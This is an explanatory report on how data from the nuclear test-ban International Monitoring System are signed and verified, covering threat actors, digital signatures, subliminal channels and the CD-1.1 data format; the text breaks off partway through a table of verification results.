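# Authentication and secure transmission of nuclear test-ban monitoring data

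## What is the test-ban monitoring network, and who might want to falsify its data?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, whether for weapons or any other purpose. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature two weeks later. The treaty provides for a worldwide network of sensors, the International Monitoring System (IMS), to check whether states comply. The network sends its recordings to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna, which analyses them and passes both the recordings and the analysis to member states. The treaty is not yet in force, but the network is about 90% complete and operates provisionally. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017.

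Article I of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (CTBTO, 2022) obliges each party "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty takes effect 180 days after it has been ratified by all 44 named states, which took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. By July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, most recently Tonga (CTBTO, 2026). Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing: those of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed either. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021), and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

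The delay makes the monitoring data more important, because nobody can yet send inspectors to settle doubts about what the sensors recorded. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, in which an international team searches the place of a suspected test. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation in Vienna, explained in a November interview, Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), that these inspections become possible only once the treaty is in force. About 250 experts were then rehearsing one in Namibia.

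### From the sensor to the member states

The network uses four technologies. Seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground and are the main way to detect underground tests. Hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans. Infrasound stations detect sound in the atmosphere that is too low-pitched for humans to hear. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and 40 of them are also due to measure radioactive noble gases, which can seep out of an underground explosion. The first three technologies produce continuous recordings, known as waveform data. Waveforms can show that an explosion happened, and where and when, but radionuclide data may be needed to show that it was nuclear. Sixteen laboratories support the radionuclide stations by analysing samples.

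The planned and certified numbers below come from the treaty and CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A certified facility has met the technical specifications and counts as an operating part of the network.

| Type of facility | Planned | Certified at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | 11 |
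| Infrasound stations | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | 14 |
| Total | 337 | 307 |

Another infrasound station, IS54 in Antarctica, was certified on 5 October 2026. In July, a cable repair at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, gave the network full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time, as CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* (2026) announced.

At a seismic station, electronics convert the movement of a sensor in the ground into a stream of numbers. The station computer packs the numbers into blocks called frames, each typically covering several seconds. Hardware or software called an authenticator attaches a digital signature, a number that lets others check later whether the data have changed. The frames then travel over the Global Communications Infrastructure (GCI), a private network made up mostly of satellite links. Primary seismic stations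 must send data continuously, while auxiliary stations send data when the IDC requests them. Both kinds may send data directly to Vienna or through a National Data Centre (NDC), which a member state runs to receive and sometimes forward monitoring data. Some recordings therefore pass through a second national institution before any international official sees them.

At the IDC, software and human analysts combine signals from many stations into lists of events, with a time, place and size for each. The treaty leaves it to the member states, not the IDC, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. Member states are entitled to the raw data as well as the finished bulletins, and their NDCs can repeat the analysis. Each government therefore needs to be able to check for itself that a recording is genuine, without relying on the staff in Vienna.

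The IDC is part of the Provisional Technical Secretariat, the international staff who build and run the system until the treaty enters into force. The Secretariat answers to a Preparatory Commission made up of all the signatory states. CTBTO usually refers to the Commission and the Secretariat together.

### Stations in the hands of the states they watch

The treaty places the IMS under the authority of the Secretariat, but requires the stations to be "owned and operated by the States hosting" them or otherwise responsible for them. In practice, local institutions operate certified facilities under contract, according to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. These may be universities, geological surveys or government agencies. For example, the Hydrographic Department runs the Thai seismic station PS41, according to Thailand's nuclear regulator, the Office of Atoms for Peace (2026).

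The American case shows how closely an operator can be tied to an interested party. IS54 belongs to the Wilson Alaska Technical Center at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, which also monitors nuclear activity for the US government. The center operates 21 other IMS stations, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026), which makes it responsible for about one in fifteen of the planned total. Russia and China host stations too. None of this suggests that any operator has altered data. But the Russian and US governments would be unwise to rely on an operator's reputation when they receive recordings from each other's stations.

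The treaty's drafters left the stations to national operators, subject to conditions, rather than staffing them with international officials. They wanted verification to respect sovereignty and intrude as little as possible, and a resident foreign staff would have been expensive with 89 host countries and many remote sites. A host state must meet the security and authentication requirements in the operational manuals and let the Secretariat in to check equipment and communication links. Until the treaty enters into force, though, cooperation rests on separate agreements with each host. By the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 had signed one, and 42 of these agreements were in force.

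### Who might interfere, and why

A host state that has tested a weapon has the clearest motive, because it would like its own stations to show no sign of the test. Its people have the keys to the building, know the equipment and can work undisturbed for hours. They might replace the incriminating data with an old recording, weaken the signal before it reaches the computer, or let the station fail. A failure may be the easiest to explain away, since equipment often breaks down. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support during 2025.

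Other countries' stations limit what such a state can gain. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, said the network can detect explosions equivalent to roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more, about 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Many stations in many countries would register a test far above that size, so silencing the domestic ones would do little except draw attention to them. A state would probably be most tempted to tamper with its data when a test is near the threshold, because the nearest station may record the clearest signal and the distant ones only a doubtful trace.

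A state might instead fabricate evidence of another state's test, either to discredit a rival or to justify resuming its own tests. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that President Trump has already accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny. A forged recording that appeared to come from a trusted station would give such an accusation the credibility of the whole network.

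Once the treaty is in force, a government could also use forged data to help justify an on-site inspection in another country, perhaps to get a look at a neighbour's military site. Inspection requests may rest on IMS data, and an approved inspection can cover up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 more. The treaty forbids unfounded or abusive requests, and the Executive Council, its governing committee, may suspend an offender's right to request inspections. That penalty works poorly against a government that inserts false data undetected, because its request would look sincere.

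A guilty state could also exploit the possibility of forgery by claiming that genuine recordings of its test were faked. Good authentication removes this excuse and protects innocent states from false accusations.

Outsiders may only want to disrupt the network. A hostile intelligence service or a group of criminals could jam a satellite link, flood a computer with traffic or cut a station's power, either to embarrass the organisation or to cut off data from part of the network at a chosen moment. Blocking data takes less skill than forging data convincingly.

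An insider in Vienna might also falsify data. The Secretariat has nearly 300 staff from more than 90 countries, and some of them handle the data after it leaves the station, where locks no longer protect it. A dishonest official might alter the archive, keep a detection out of a bulletin or favour a home government in some less visible way. The treaty bars staff from taking instructions from any government, and bars governments from trying to influence them, but these rules would not stop somebody willing to break them. A stronger safeguard is member states' access to the raw data. If the signature made at the station stays attached, a government can check the recording without trusting anyone at the IDC.

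These parties can overlap or work together. A host state might forge a recording at its own station to implicate a neighbour, or have one of its nationals in Vienna help conceal a gap in the station's data.

### What kind of security the data need

Security engineers distinguish four properties that people lump together as "secure" in ordinary speech. *Integrity* means that nobody has changed the data since a given point, in this case the moment of signing. *Authenticity* means that the data come from the station named as their source. *Availability* means that the data arrive in usable form when people need them. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people can read them.

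Integrity and authenticity matter most for test-ban data, because an undetected forgery can mislead every government that relies on it, while a gap in a recording is visible and other stations may fill it. Availability is nearly as important, because a host that cannot forge a recording can still withhold one. A network with frequent gaps in its data would be a poor deterrent, even if its signatures were perfect.

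Confidentiality is by far the lowest security priority, unlike in most military and commercial systems. The treaty promises all parties "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data", so making recordings readable to only a few would defeat the purpose. Parties must still protect information they receive in confidence and use it only in connection with the treaty, and the keys used to sign the data must stay secret.

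### Hashes and digital signatures

A 1997 decision requires the network to authenticate all its data. Digital signatures provide both authenticity and integrity. Creating one usually starts with a *hash function*, a fixed procedure that turns any amount of data into one short number, called the hash. The same data always give the same hash, and with a good hash function even a tiny change to the data gives a different one.

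Suppose that a station takes four readings of ground motion: 2, 2, 9 and 2. The 9 is the jolt from an explosion. A toy recipe might multiply each reading by its position in the row, add up the results and keep the remainder after division by 33:

(1 × 2) + (2 × 2) + (3 × 9) + (4 × 2) = 41, remainder 8.

The hash is 8. If someone removes the jolt by changing the readings to 2, 2, 2 and 2, the sum and the hash both become 20. The hash alone doesn't protect the readings, because whoever changes them can also compute and send the new hash. The station therefore has to mark the hash in a way that nobody else can imitate.

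The station does this with a pair of matching numbers. It keeps one, the *private key*, secret, and anyone may know the other, the *public key*. Suppose the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and the publicly known divisor is again 33. To sign, the station raises the hash to the power of its private key, divides by 33 and takes the remainder. Here 8⁷ is 2,097,152, which leaves a remainder of 2. This remainder is the *digital signature*, which the station sends with the readings. A checker in Vienna, or in any member state, raises the signature to the power of the public key, 2³ = 8, and computes the hash of the readings that arrived. Both numbers are 8 if the readings are the true ones. If the flattened readings arrive instead, their hash is 20, which doesn't match the 8 from the signature, so the checker knows that something is wrong.

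To get the flattened record accepted, a forger would need the signature that fits 20, which is 26. With numbers this small, anyone can find it by trial and error. A forger could also replace the true record with the harmless readings 3, 5, 4 and 4 and keep the old signature, because those readings also have the hash 41. Real systems guard against both attacks by using much larger numbers. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody has published two inputs that share one. RSA, the signature scheme whose arithmetic the example borrows, normally uses a divisor more than 600 digits long. Other schemes use different mathematics, but the sender still signs with a private key and others check the signature with a public key.

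A valid signature shows that the readings were signed with a particular key and have not changed since. It does not keep the readings secret, guarantee their delivery, or show that they were genuine before they were signed. If an operator feeds the sensor a false vibration, the authenticator will still sign the result. If the host state obtains the private key, it can sign any recording it likes.

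## Why are the data signed with public keys rather than protected by a shared secret?

The test-ban network's signatures grew out of earlier work on how the United States and the Soviet Union could trust seismometers on each other's soil. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers US nuclear weapons, worked on this problem for nearly two decades. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician there, announced a complete technical solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988).

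*Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (Omura, 1990) describes a plan for two countries to install seismometers on each other's territory to detect underground explosions. The *host* is the state where an instrument is installed, and the *monitor* is the state that wants its readings. The monitor fears that the host will replace the real readings with harmless ones. The host fears that the instrument will secretly transmit spying data along with the ground motion, so it wants to read everything the instrument sends. Other governments, or the United Nations, may have to settle disputes between them and will want proof that neither side fabricated the record.

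Simmons assumed that both host and monitor would cheat if they could, and that the instrument records ground motion accurately, so a cheater could only forge data, alter them or resend old data. Designers can prevent the reuse of old data by including the time or a running count in each protected message. Whether they can prevent forgery and alteration depends on who holds which key.

### Encryption

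The monitor could seal an encryption unit into the instrument and keep a copy of its secret key at home. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains how encryption can then also prove where a message came from. The unit adds something the monitor expects, such as 16 zeros after a 48-bit message, and encrypts all 64 bits together. Of the 2⁶⁴ possible encrypted blocks, only 2⁴⁸ decrypt to a block ending in 16 zeros. A host that invents a block without knowing the key therefore has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting it accepted, and adding more zeros lowers that chance.

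Encrypting the data with a secret key protects the monitor, but the host cannot read the data leaving its territory. The host cannot tell whether they describe an earthquake or a nearby missile base, so the monitor could cheat without being detected.

The monitor could give the host the key after each message, so that the host can decrypt the message and check it for anything extra. But the message has already been sent by then, and because a seismometer transmits day and night, the host would always be trusting the monitor about the latest data. If the host gets the key in advance, it can forge readings, because the same key encrypts and decrypts. Simmons saw no way around this dilemma while both sides used a single key.

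### Message authentication codes

A message authentication code removes the host's main complaint, because the readings travel unencrypted. The instrument attaches a short check value, which it computes from the readings and a secret key. The most common recipe is called HMAC:

HMAC(K, M) = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ M))

Here M is the message, K is the secret key, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and a and b are fixed public constants. The sign ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. The instrument hashes the message together with the key, then hashes the result with the key again. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the answers. Someone who changes the readings without knowing K cannot work out the new check value.

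Engineers call this "authentication without secrecy", although *Authentication Without Secrets* (Pierson and Robertson, 2015) points out that it still depends on a small secret. That secret is the weakness, because anyone who can check a code can also make one. If only the monitor and the instrument hold the key, the monitor can fabricate data showing an explosion and give them a valid code. If the host also holds the key, it can remove a real explosion from the data and give the altered version a valid code. Giving a judge the key doesn't settle a dispute, because a valid code shows only that someone with the key produced the record.

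Simmons's *Authentication codes that permit arbitration* (1987) describes a partial remedy, codes that let a designated arbiter determine, with high probability, whether the sender or the receiver is cheating. But everyone has to accept the arbiter. Two superpowers might agree on one, though agreement among all the signatories of the test-ban treaty would be much harder to reach.

### Signatures, and who can still forge them

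With digital signatures, the host country can have the public key before any data flow and check each message before letting it leave the country, but it cannot use that key to forge messages. Neither side therefore has to trust the other, even briefly.

Suppose an American seismometer in the Soviet Union records the jolt from the earlier example (2, 2, 9, 2). The United States presents the record to the United Nations as evidence of a nuclear test, and the Soviet Union replies that the United States made it up. The table compares a code, whose key both the United States and the instrument hold, with a signature, whose private key exists only inside the instrument.

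| | Shared-key code | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|
| Who can forge the record? | Washington, and Moscow too if it has the key | Neither |
| Who can check it? | Only those who have the secret key | Anyone, using the public key |
| Who can convince an arbiter? | Nobody | Anyone who has the signed record |

The signature column is correct only if nobody has a copy of the private key. Washington built the instrument, and if its engineers kept a copy, Washington could sign false records. Moscow would know they were false but could not prove it.

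Simmons's 1988 solution was to chain two or more authentication devices, each supplied by a different party. For example, an American unit might sign the readings, a Soviet unit might sign the result, and a third party might add another signature. A forger would need every party's keys, so each party has to trust only its own unit. The chain also stops a government from disowning a genuine record. If it published its own private key and claimed that anyone could have forged its signature, the other signatures would still authenticate the record.

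### Messages hidden inside a signature

The host can read the measurements, but the signature beside them is a long number that looks random. Simmons realised that the signature could carry a secret message, and explained the danger with a story about two prisoners. They may exchange letters only through the warden, who reads every word and might forge a letter. The warden lets them mark their letters to prove who wrote them, and they hide their escape plans in the marks. Simmons called this a *subliminal channel*. With the story, academic cryptographers could work on the problem while its real setting, arms control, was still secret.

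In the simplest version, the sender has two secret keys that both match the same public key. The sender signs with one key to send a 0 and with the other to send a 1. The host finds every signature valid, but an accomplice who holds both secret keys can tell which one the sender used.

Some signature schemes can hide much more information. In Taher ElGamal's scheme, the signer picks a new random number for every signature, so the same message has many valid signatures. A dishonest signer can use a secret message in place of the random number.

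Small numbers show how this works. Suppose that the scheme uses the public numbers 23 and 5, and that the private key is 3. The public key is the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, which is 10. The signer wants to sign the hash 8 and hide the number 7:

1. The signer divides 5⁷ by 23. The remainder, 17, is the first half of the signature.
2. The signer finds a number y for which (3 × 17) + (7 × y) leaves a remainder of 8 after division by 22. The answer, 19, is the second half.
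3. The host checks the signature by dividing 10¹⁷ × 17¹⁹ by 23, and then 5⁸ by 23. Both leave a remainder of 16, so the signature is valid.
4. An accomplice who has the private key puts 3, 17, 19 and 8 into the equation from step 2 and solves it for the missing number, 7.

With numbers of realistic size, the host cannot tell the hidden message from a genuinely random choice. Simmons calculated that the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

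Even a few hidden bits can do damage. One arms-control proposal would have let Moscow verify the number of US missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them, but ten bits are enough to identify one silo. A test-ban station could leak far more. If each ten-second block of data had a signature with 160 spare bits, a rigged authenticator could send out about 170 kilobytes a day, roughly the text of a short book. The authenticator could leak only what it had access to, and the ground-motion data are already open to everyone.

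The ElGamal trick works only if the accomplice has the private key, so keeping that key inside the authenticator blocks it. A rigged device could still try random numbers until the signature ended in the right digits. Hiding ten bits this way would take about 1,000 attempts. The RSA arithmetic in the earlier example allows only one signature for each hash, so a device using it could not do this. Hosts have good reason to care which signature scheme the station uses and who builds the authenticator. This does not make shared-key codes preferable, because a host without the key cannot check them at all.

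### The choice for the test-ban treaty

*Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (1992) describes a signing module that Sandia had built for treaty monitoring. The module used the new US Digital Signature Standard, which was based on ElGamal's scheme. Sandia was already considering multilateral treaties, which considerably strengthen the case for signatures.

A test-ban network could use shared keys in two ways. Each station could share one key with the IDC, but governments would then have to trust the staff in Vienna, any of whom might forge a record if they obtained the key. Alternatively, each of the 188 signatories could share a separate key with each of the 321 stations, which would require 60,348 keys. Every station would then have to attach 188 authentication codes to each block of data. At 32 bytes each, these would take up about 6,000 bytes, compared with 64 bytes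 for a typical modern signature. A government could check its own code but couldn't use it to convince anyone else that the data were authentic.

Sandia recommended public keys for the test-ban treaty in 1996, the year negotiators finished the text. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) considered authenticating data at various points in the network, or not at all, and recommended doing so at all critical monitoring stations. That August, Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* extended this advice to the commands that stations receive.

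The treaty text published by CTBTO does not specify an authentication method. Article IV forbids states to interfere with the verification system but deals with authentication mainly as a matter of cost. The organisation must pay for the "application of agreed data authentication procedures" at most stations. It pays much less towards auxiliary seismic stations but must still cover the cost of authenticating their data, so a host state cannot cite cost as a reason not to authenticate. If a state volunteers an extra national station, the Secretariat must arrange authentication there as well.

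Part I of the Protocol, an attached document with the technical rules, leaves the details to the operational manuals. Neither text mentions keys, codes or signatures. The first conference of the treaty's parties must approve the manuals, and it cannot meet until the treaty is in force.

In the meantime, the CTBTO Preparatory Commission had to make the choice. Its technical committee, Working Group B, met in April 1997 with experts from countries including China, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States. In its *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997), the group recommended authenticating all IMS data. Stations would use hardware or software authenticators, and the IDC would also check whether data from different stations agreed.

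According to the report's appendix on authentication, the data that reach the IDC should "truly represent the signals being recorded at the station". The appendix specifies digital signatures made with a private key "known to no one". This is simpler than Simmons's chain of devices because a single authenticator can do the job, but it makes that one key more important. Pierson and Robertson warn that an authentication system can fail completely once an adversary learns its secret. They consider signing reasonably safe behind "guards and guns", but the guards at a test-ban station may work for the state under suspicion. The appendix therefore also calls for tamper protection there.

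The working group wanted "an adequate level of data protection at a reasonable cost". The measures were to avoid:

- major and costly upgrades or redesigns of existing stations;
- a significant increase in the cost of new stations;
- undue complications for maintenance staff; and
- interference with national use of the data, either at the station or at an NDC.

Many future IMS stations were already recording earthquakes for national institutions, which were unlikely to welcome an expensive new system that stopped them from reading their own data. Signed data remain readable, so seismologists with no interest in the treaty can use them and ignore the signatures.

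New stations were to get authenticators first. If no suitable authenticator existed yet, stations built in 1997 or 1998 could add one during a later upgrade, as could existing stations. The plan had seven phases, from design to operation, each lasting four to six months, or 28 to 42 months in total if they ran one after another. The group had agreed on the principle, but the signature algorithm, equipment and key management still needed work.

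### The case for cheaper codes

Mukhortova and Afonin, of a nuclear research university in Moscow, still see a role for shared-key codes in a different part of the test-ban system, the tablets that on-site inspectors would use to send measurements to a server. In *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data* (2025), they timed HMAC, a shared-key code, against ECDSA, a common signature scheme, on an ordinary desktop computer, and HMAC was faster. It also needs no public key infrastructure. They recommend HMAC with frequent key changes for large volumes of operational data, and signatures for critical evidence.

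This makes sense for inspectors, whose tablets and server both belong to the inspection team. Someone can also decide during an inspection which measurements are important enough to sign. At a monitoring station, nobody knows in advance which ten seconds will contain an explosion, so any of the routine data could be critical evidence. The sender and the receiver may also be adversaries. HMAC cannot settle a dispute between them because, as Mukhortova and Afonin acknowledge, it does not provide *non-repudiation*, the assurance that a sender cannot later deny having sent the data.

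Public-key signing is slower, but this matters less because a station signs only the short hash of each block, however many readings the block contains. Even the smart-card chip that Omura described in 1990 could do the main calculation for a 512-bit public-key scheme in about two seconds, fast enough for ten-second blocks. Keys must be longer today, but hardware has improved much more than key lengths have grown. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) reports that Sandia has developed a fast, low-power ECDSA signature processor intended for monitoring devices.

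Shared keys do not remove the work of managing keys either. Craft observes in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* that any cryptographic authentication needs a trusted way to create and distribute keys. With shared keys, every copy must also stay secret, both at the station and at the receiving end.

A system can use both public-key signatures and a shared secret, as does the "Red Box" that Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe for monitoring nuclear warheads. The box checks that data come from genuine monitoring equipment, signs them and sends them to the host, which reviews them before passing them to the monitor. A test-ban station could similarly use a shared-key code between a sensor and an authenticator inside the same sealed enclosure, where no outsider needs to check the code. The data still need a signature once they leave the enclosure.

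Mukhortova and Afonin also suggest signatures that only chosen parties can check, such as the organisation's servers and the inspected state. These would suit inspections, which may collect confidential information about military sites, but would be a poor fit for station data, which every member state needs to be able to check.

The strongest argument for HMAC is that it would remain secure against a sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which could work out RSA and ECDSA private keys from the public keys. But everyone who held the shared HMAC key could still forge the data, so the quantum threat is a reason to move stations to newer signature schemes designed to resist quantum attacks rather than to HMAC.

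## How are seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data signed and checked?

Stations send waveform data in the CD-1.1 (continuous data) format, which defines how a station packs its readings, attaches signatures and exchanges messages with the receiving computer. The specification is IDC document 3.4.3, whose revision 0.2 dates from December 2001. Harris, Carr and Coram (2017) note in *IDC Re-Engineering Phase 2 Iteration E1 Use Cases* that the IDC also uses CD-1.1 to pass recordings on to NDCs, so the station's signatures can reach member states.

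A station signs its data in pieces called *channel subframes*. A subframe typically holds ten seconds of readings from one channel, such as the vertical motion at one seismometer. A frame combines the subframes from all the station's channels for the same ten seconds, and it can carry its own signature.

### From ground motion to a signed subframe

When shaking from an explosion reaches a seismometer, the instrument produces a varying voltage, which a device called a digitiser turns into numbers. *Europa Digitiser Manual* (Jevtovic, Catalfamo and Booyens, 2001) describes a model made by the Canadian company Nanometrics. It samples the voltage 256,000 times a second, then filters this down to between 10 and 500 readings a second. At 40 a second, ten seconds of data from one channel contains 400 readings. Each reading has 24 bits, enough for nearly 17 million different values, so the same instrument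 can record both faint and strong shaking.

A GPS receiver keeps the digitiser's clock on universal time. If the receiver loses the satellite signal, the clock runs on its own oscillator until the signal returns.

The station then adds the information a seismologist needs to interpret the readings. Most of the examples below come from a subframe printout in the *Guralp Systems CD1.1 User Manual*, written for equipment from a British manufacturer.

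| Part of the subframe | Example |
|---|---|
| Channel and sensor description | Channel HHZ (vertical motion) at site 3K55, with calibration values |
| Time and length | Starts on day 355 of 2009 at 16:03:30 and lasts 10,000 milliseconds |
| Number of readings | 800 |
| Status | Warnings about the clock, power supply and vault door |
| Readings | The ground motion itself, usually compressed |
| Key number and signature | Which key signed the subframe, and the result |

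The station computes a hash of the subframe, and a hardware token signs the hash. The signature covers the description, the time and the status as well as the readings. It would fail to verify if a forger moved a genuine recording to another hour, attributed it to another sensor or deleted the warning that somebody opened the vault door.

The token is a small card that generates its own pair of keys. Güralp Systems' *CD1.1 Tools for CMG-EAMs and CMG-DCMs with Platinum firmware* (2010) explains that the private key stays in the card's hardware and never appears in the digitiser's files. The public key can leave the card, and a certificate authority signs a statement linking it to the station. Once an operator switches authentication on, Güralp's software sends nothing without a signature, so the data stop if someone deletes the key in use. The manufacturer accepts the risk of losing data to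 avoid sending unsigned data by mistake.

### Assembling the frame

Many stations are arrays, with several sensors spread over a wide area and a central computer that collects their data. In an example from Güralp Systems, subframes from three sensors take one, two and three seconds to reach the central computer. If the ten-second recording starts at 12:00:00, the subframes arrive at 12:00:11, 12:00:12 and 12:00:13.

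The central computer has no fixed list of subframes to expect, because sensors may fail and operators may add more. It therefore waits for a set time after the first subframe arrives, three seconds in this example, and sends whatever it has received by 12:00:14. If the third link fails for five seconds, its subframe arrives at 12:00:18 and is sent alone in a second frame at 12:00:21. With an eight-second wait, the computer could have sent all three subframes together, but not until 12:00:19.

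Each subframe has its own signature, so a late one can travel in a different frame and still pass the check. The subframe must be complete, because the receiver needs every signed byte to recompute the hash. Nanometrics' *NmxToCD11 Version 1.12 User Guide* (2005) describes a program that holds back any channel with missing readings and sends the others. If the missing readings arrive later, the program sends that channel in a new frame.

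In Nanometrics' system, the digitiser signs a CD-1.1 subframe, then sends the readings and the signed header separately in the company's own format. A workstation reassembles the subframe before sending it to Vienna, and must reproduce it bit for bit or the signature check will fail. The workstation can therefore lose or delay data, but any alteration would be detected.

### Checksums, sequence numbers and time stamps

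A signature alone does not deal well with ordinary transmission faults. If electrical noise scrambles a radio message, the operator wants to know at once and get another copy, rather than wait for Vienna to report a failed signature. The Europa digitiser therefore adds a 16-bit *checksum*, a short number computed from the contents, to each packet it sends. A randomly scrambled packet has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching its checksum. Like a hash without a signature, the checksum does not protect against forgery.

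The receiver uses sequence numbers to detect lost frames. If frames 501 and 503 arrive without 502, it can request the missing one from the sender, which keeps recent data for this purpose. After an outage, Nanometrics' program sends the newest data first, so that analysts see current data before the backlog. It also resends, once, any frames that the IDC never acknowledged.

The digitiser signs its subframes before the frame exists, so those signatures cannot cover the frame's number. Only the frame signature can, and Nanometrics makes that signature optional. Without it, an intruder on the line could renumber frames or leave out a channel, although the subframe signatures would still protect the readings and their times.

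The time stamp is the main defence against *replay*, the reuse of old data. A host state might save ten seconds of quiet data on Tuesday and send them during a nuclear test on Wednesday. The signature would still be valid, but the data would carry Tuesday's date, and changing the date would invalidate the signature.

This defence depends on an accurate clock. Güralp's equipment reports when the clock last agreed with GPS and, by default, sets a warning if the two differ by a thousandth of a second or more. Seismologists need accurate times anyway, because they locate events by comparing when the waves reached different stations. Many of these waves travel at around 8 kilometres a second, so a one-second error can make an event seem several kilometres nearer or farther away. A host might still set the clock wrong by broadcasting false satellite signals, and the token would then sign the wrong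 time.

Stations have to show that these features work before they join the network. *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations*, by Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, describes how Sandia rehearsed the certification visits at American stations. Its staff tested what happened when a station lost GPS, power or part of its data, and checked that it reported its status correctly and resent stored data. They also made parallel recordings of the data. Receiving software that Sandia had written verified the signatures. Authentication caused trouble in the early years, partly because operators and manufacturers had no detailed specifications.

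### Checking the signature

When a frame reaches Vienna, the receiving software reads the key number in each subframe and looks up the matching certificate, which contains the station's public key. A list of revoked certificates helps establish whether the certificate was valid at the time. The software then checks the subframe's signature, and it can check the frame signature the same way.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) lists both the IDC and NDCs as validating signatures. Both get the certificates from a shared directory. An NDC can repeat the IDC's check only if it has the signed bytes as the station sent them. It cannot use a copy converted into another format, even if every reading is correct.

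Intermediate computers need not check signatures. Güralp's program for the centre of an array, for example, cannot verify them and passes the subframes on unchanged. If someone forges data on the link between a sensor and the centre, nobody notices until the data reach Vienna. The delay matters little for the treaty, although a local check would help the operator find the fault.

### The algorithms and what they cost

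The older equipment used the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), the American standard that Sandia had built into its signing module in 1992. Like the ElGamal signature in the earlier example, a DSA signature has two parts. In the original version each part is 20 bytes long, which explains the 40-byte signatures in Nanometrics' manual. Güralp's 2010 equipment also used DSA.

By 2014, Sandia was describing signatures made with ECDSA and SHA-2. ECDSA keeps DSA's two-part signature but computes it using an elliptic curve. SHA-2 is the family of hash functions that includes SHA-256.

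The change greatly improved security. By the usual estimates, breaking a DSA key of the original maximum size takes about 2⁸⁰ steps, while breaking ECDSA on a common 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸, or some 280 trillion times as many. SHA-2 also replaced SHA-1, for which researchers produced two different files with the same hash in 2017. On a 256-bit curve, each half of the signature takes 32 bytes, so the whole signature grows from 40 bytes to 64. A CD-1.1 subframe includes the length of its signature, so the format allows for such changes.

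Satellite capacity costs money, so the network's designers had reason to care about these extra bytes. Consider an array with 15 channels, each producing 40 readings a second at 24 bits, or three bytes, per reading. In ten seconds it produces

15 × 40 × 10 × 3 = 18,000 bytes.

Fifteen subframe signatures and one frame signature, each 40 bytes, add 640 bytes to a frame, or about 3.6%. Compressing the readings to half their size doubles this overhead to about 7%, because the signatures do not shrink.

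CD-1.1 sends uncompressed readings as four-byte numbers, which raises the total to 24,000 bytes and makes the signatures a smaller share of it. The table shows the extra data as a percentage of the readings.

| Ten seconds of readings | Size | Sixteen 40-byte signatures | Sixteen 64-byte signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bytes each | 18,000 bytes | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| Three bytes each, then halved by compression | 9,000 bytes | 7.1% | 11.4% |
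| Four bytes each, as in CD-1.1 | 24,000 bytes | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| Four bytes each, then halved by compression | 12,000 bytes | 5.3% | 8.5% |

Compression can shrink the data to much less than half its size when the ground is quiet. The method that both manufacturers support sends the changes in the difference between successive readings. For example, the readings 100, 102, 105 and 109 differ by 2, 3 and 4, so the changes are 1 and 1. Small numbers like these need few bits. Güralp's printout shows 800 readings in a subframe of 600 bytes. A 64-byte signature would make that subframe about 11% longer.

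The signatures add little data in absolute terms. Even the longer ones need only about 820 bits a second for all 15 channels and the frame. Nor are they the largest overhead. Nanometrics' digitiser sends each signed header in a 153-byte packet, and the signature takes up only 40 of those bytes. Most of the other bytes describe the data, and a station would have to send them anyway.

### When a check fails

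The IDC does not use data with failed signatures to detect events, according to Sandia's 2014 account. Someone who alters a recording without the key can therefore only create a gap in the usable data. A host state could create the same gap by unplugging the station, and a long run of failed signatures is harder to blame on a power cut. Failures can also have innocent causes, such as a fault in the software that rebuilds the subframes, so they need to be investigated before anyone is accused of tampering.

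Data excluded from event detection must still be kept. Sandia helped CTBTO plan a replacement for the IDC's waveform software, and *IDC System Specification Document* (Harris and Lober, 2014) sets out what the new system must do. It must check signatures when data arrive, be able to check them again later, and mark any data that it cannot authenticate. It must also keep all raw waveform data in their original format, along with the credentials that stations used to sign them, so investigators can go back to the original data if a dispute arises years later.

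A later design document goes into more detail. Harris, Burns and Hamlet (2016), in *IDC Re-Engineering Phase 2 Iteration E3 Use Case Realizations*, distinguish four results:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
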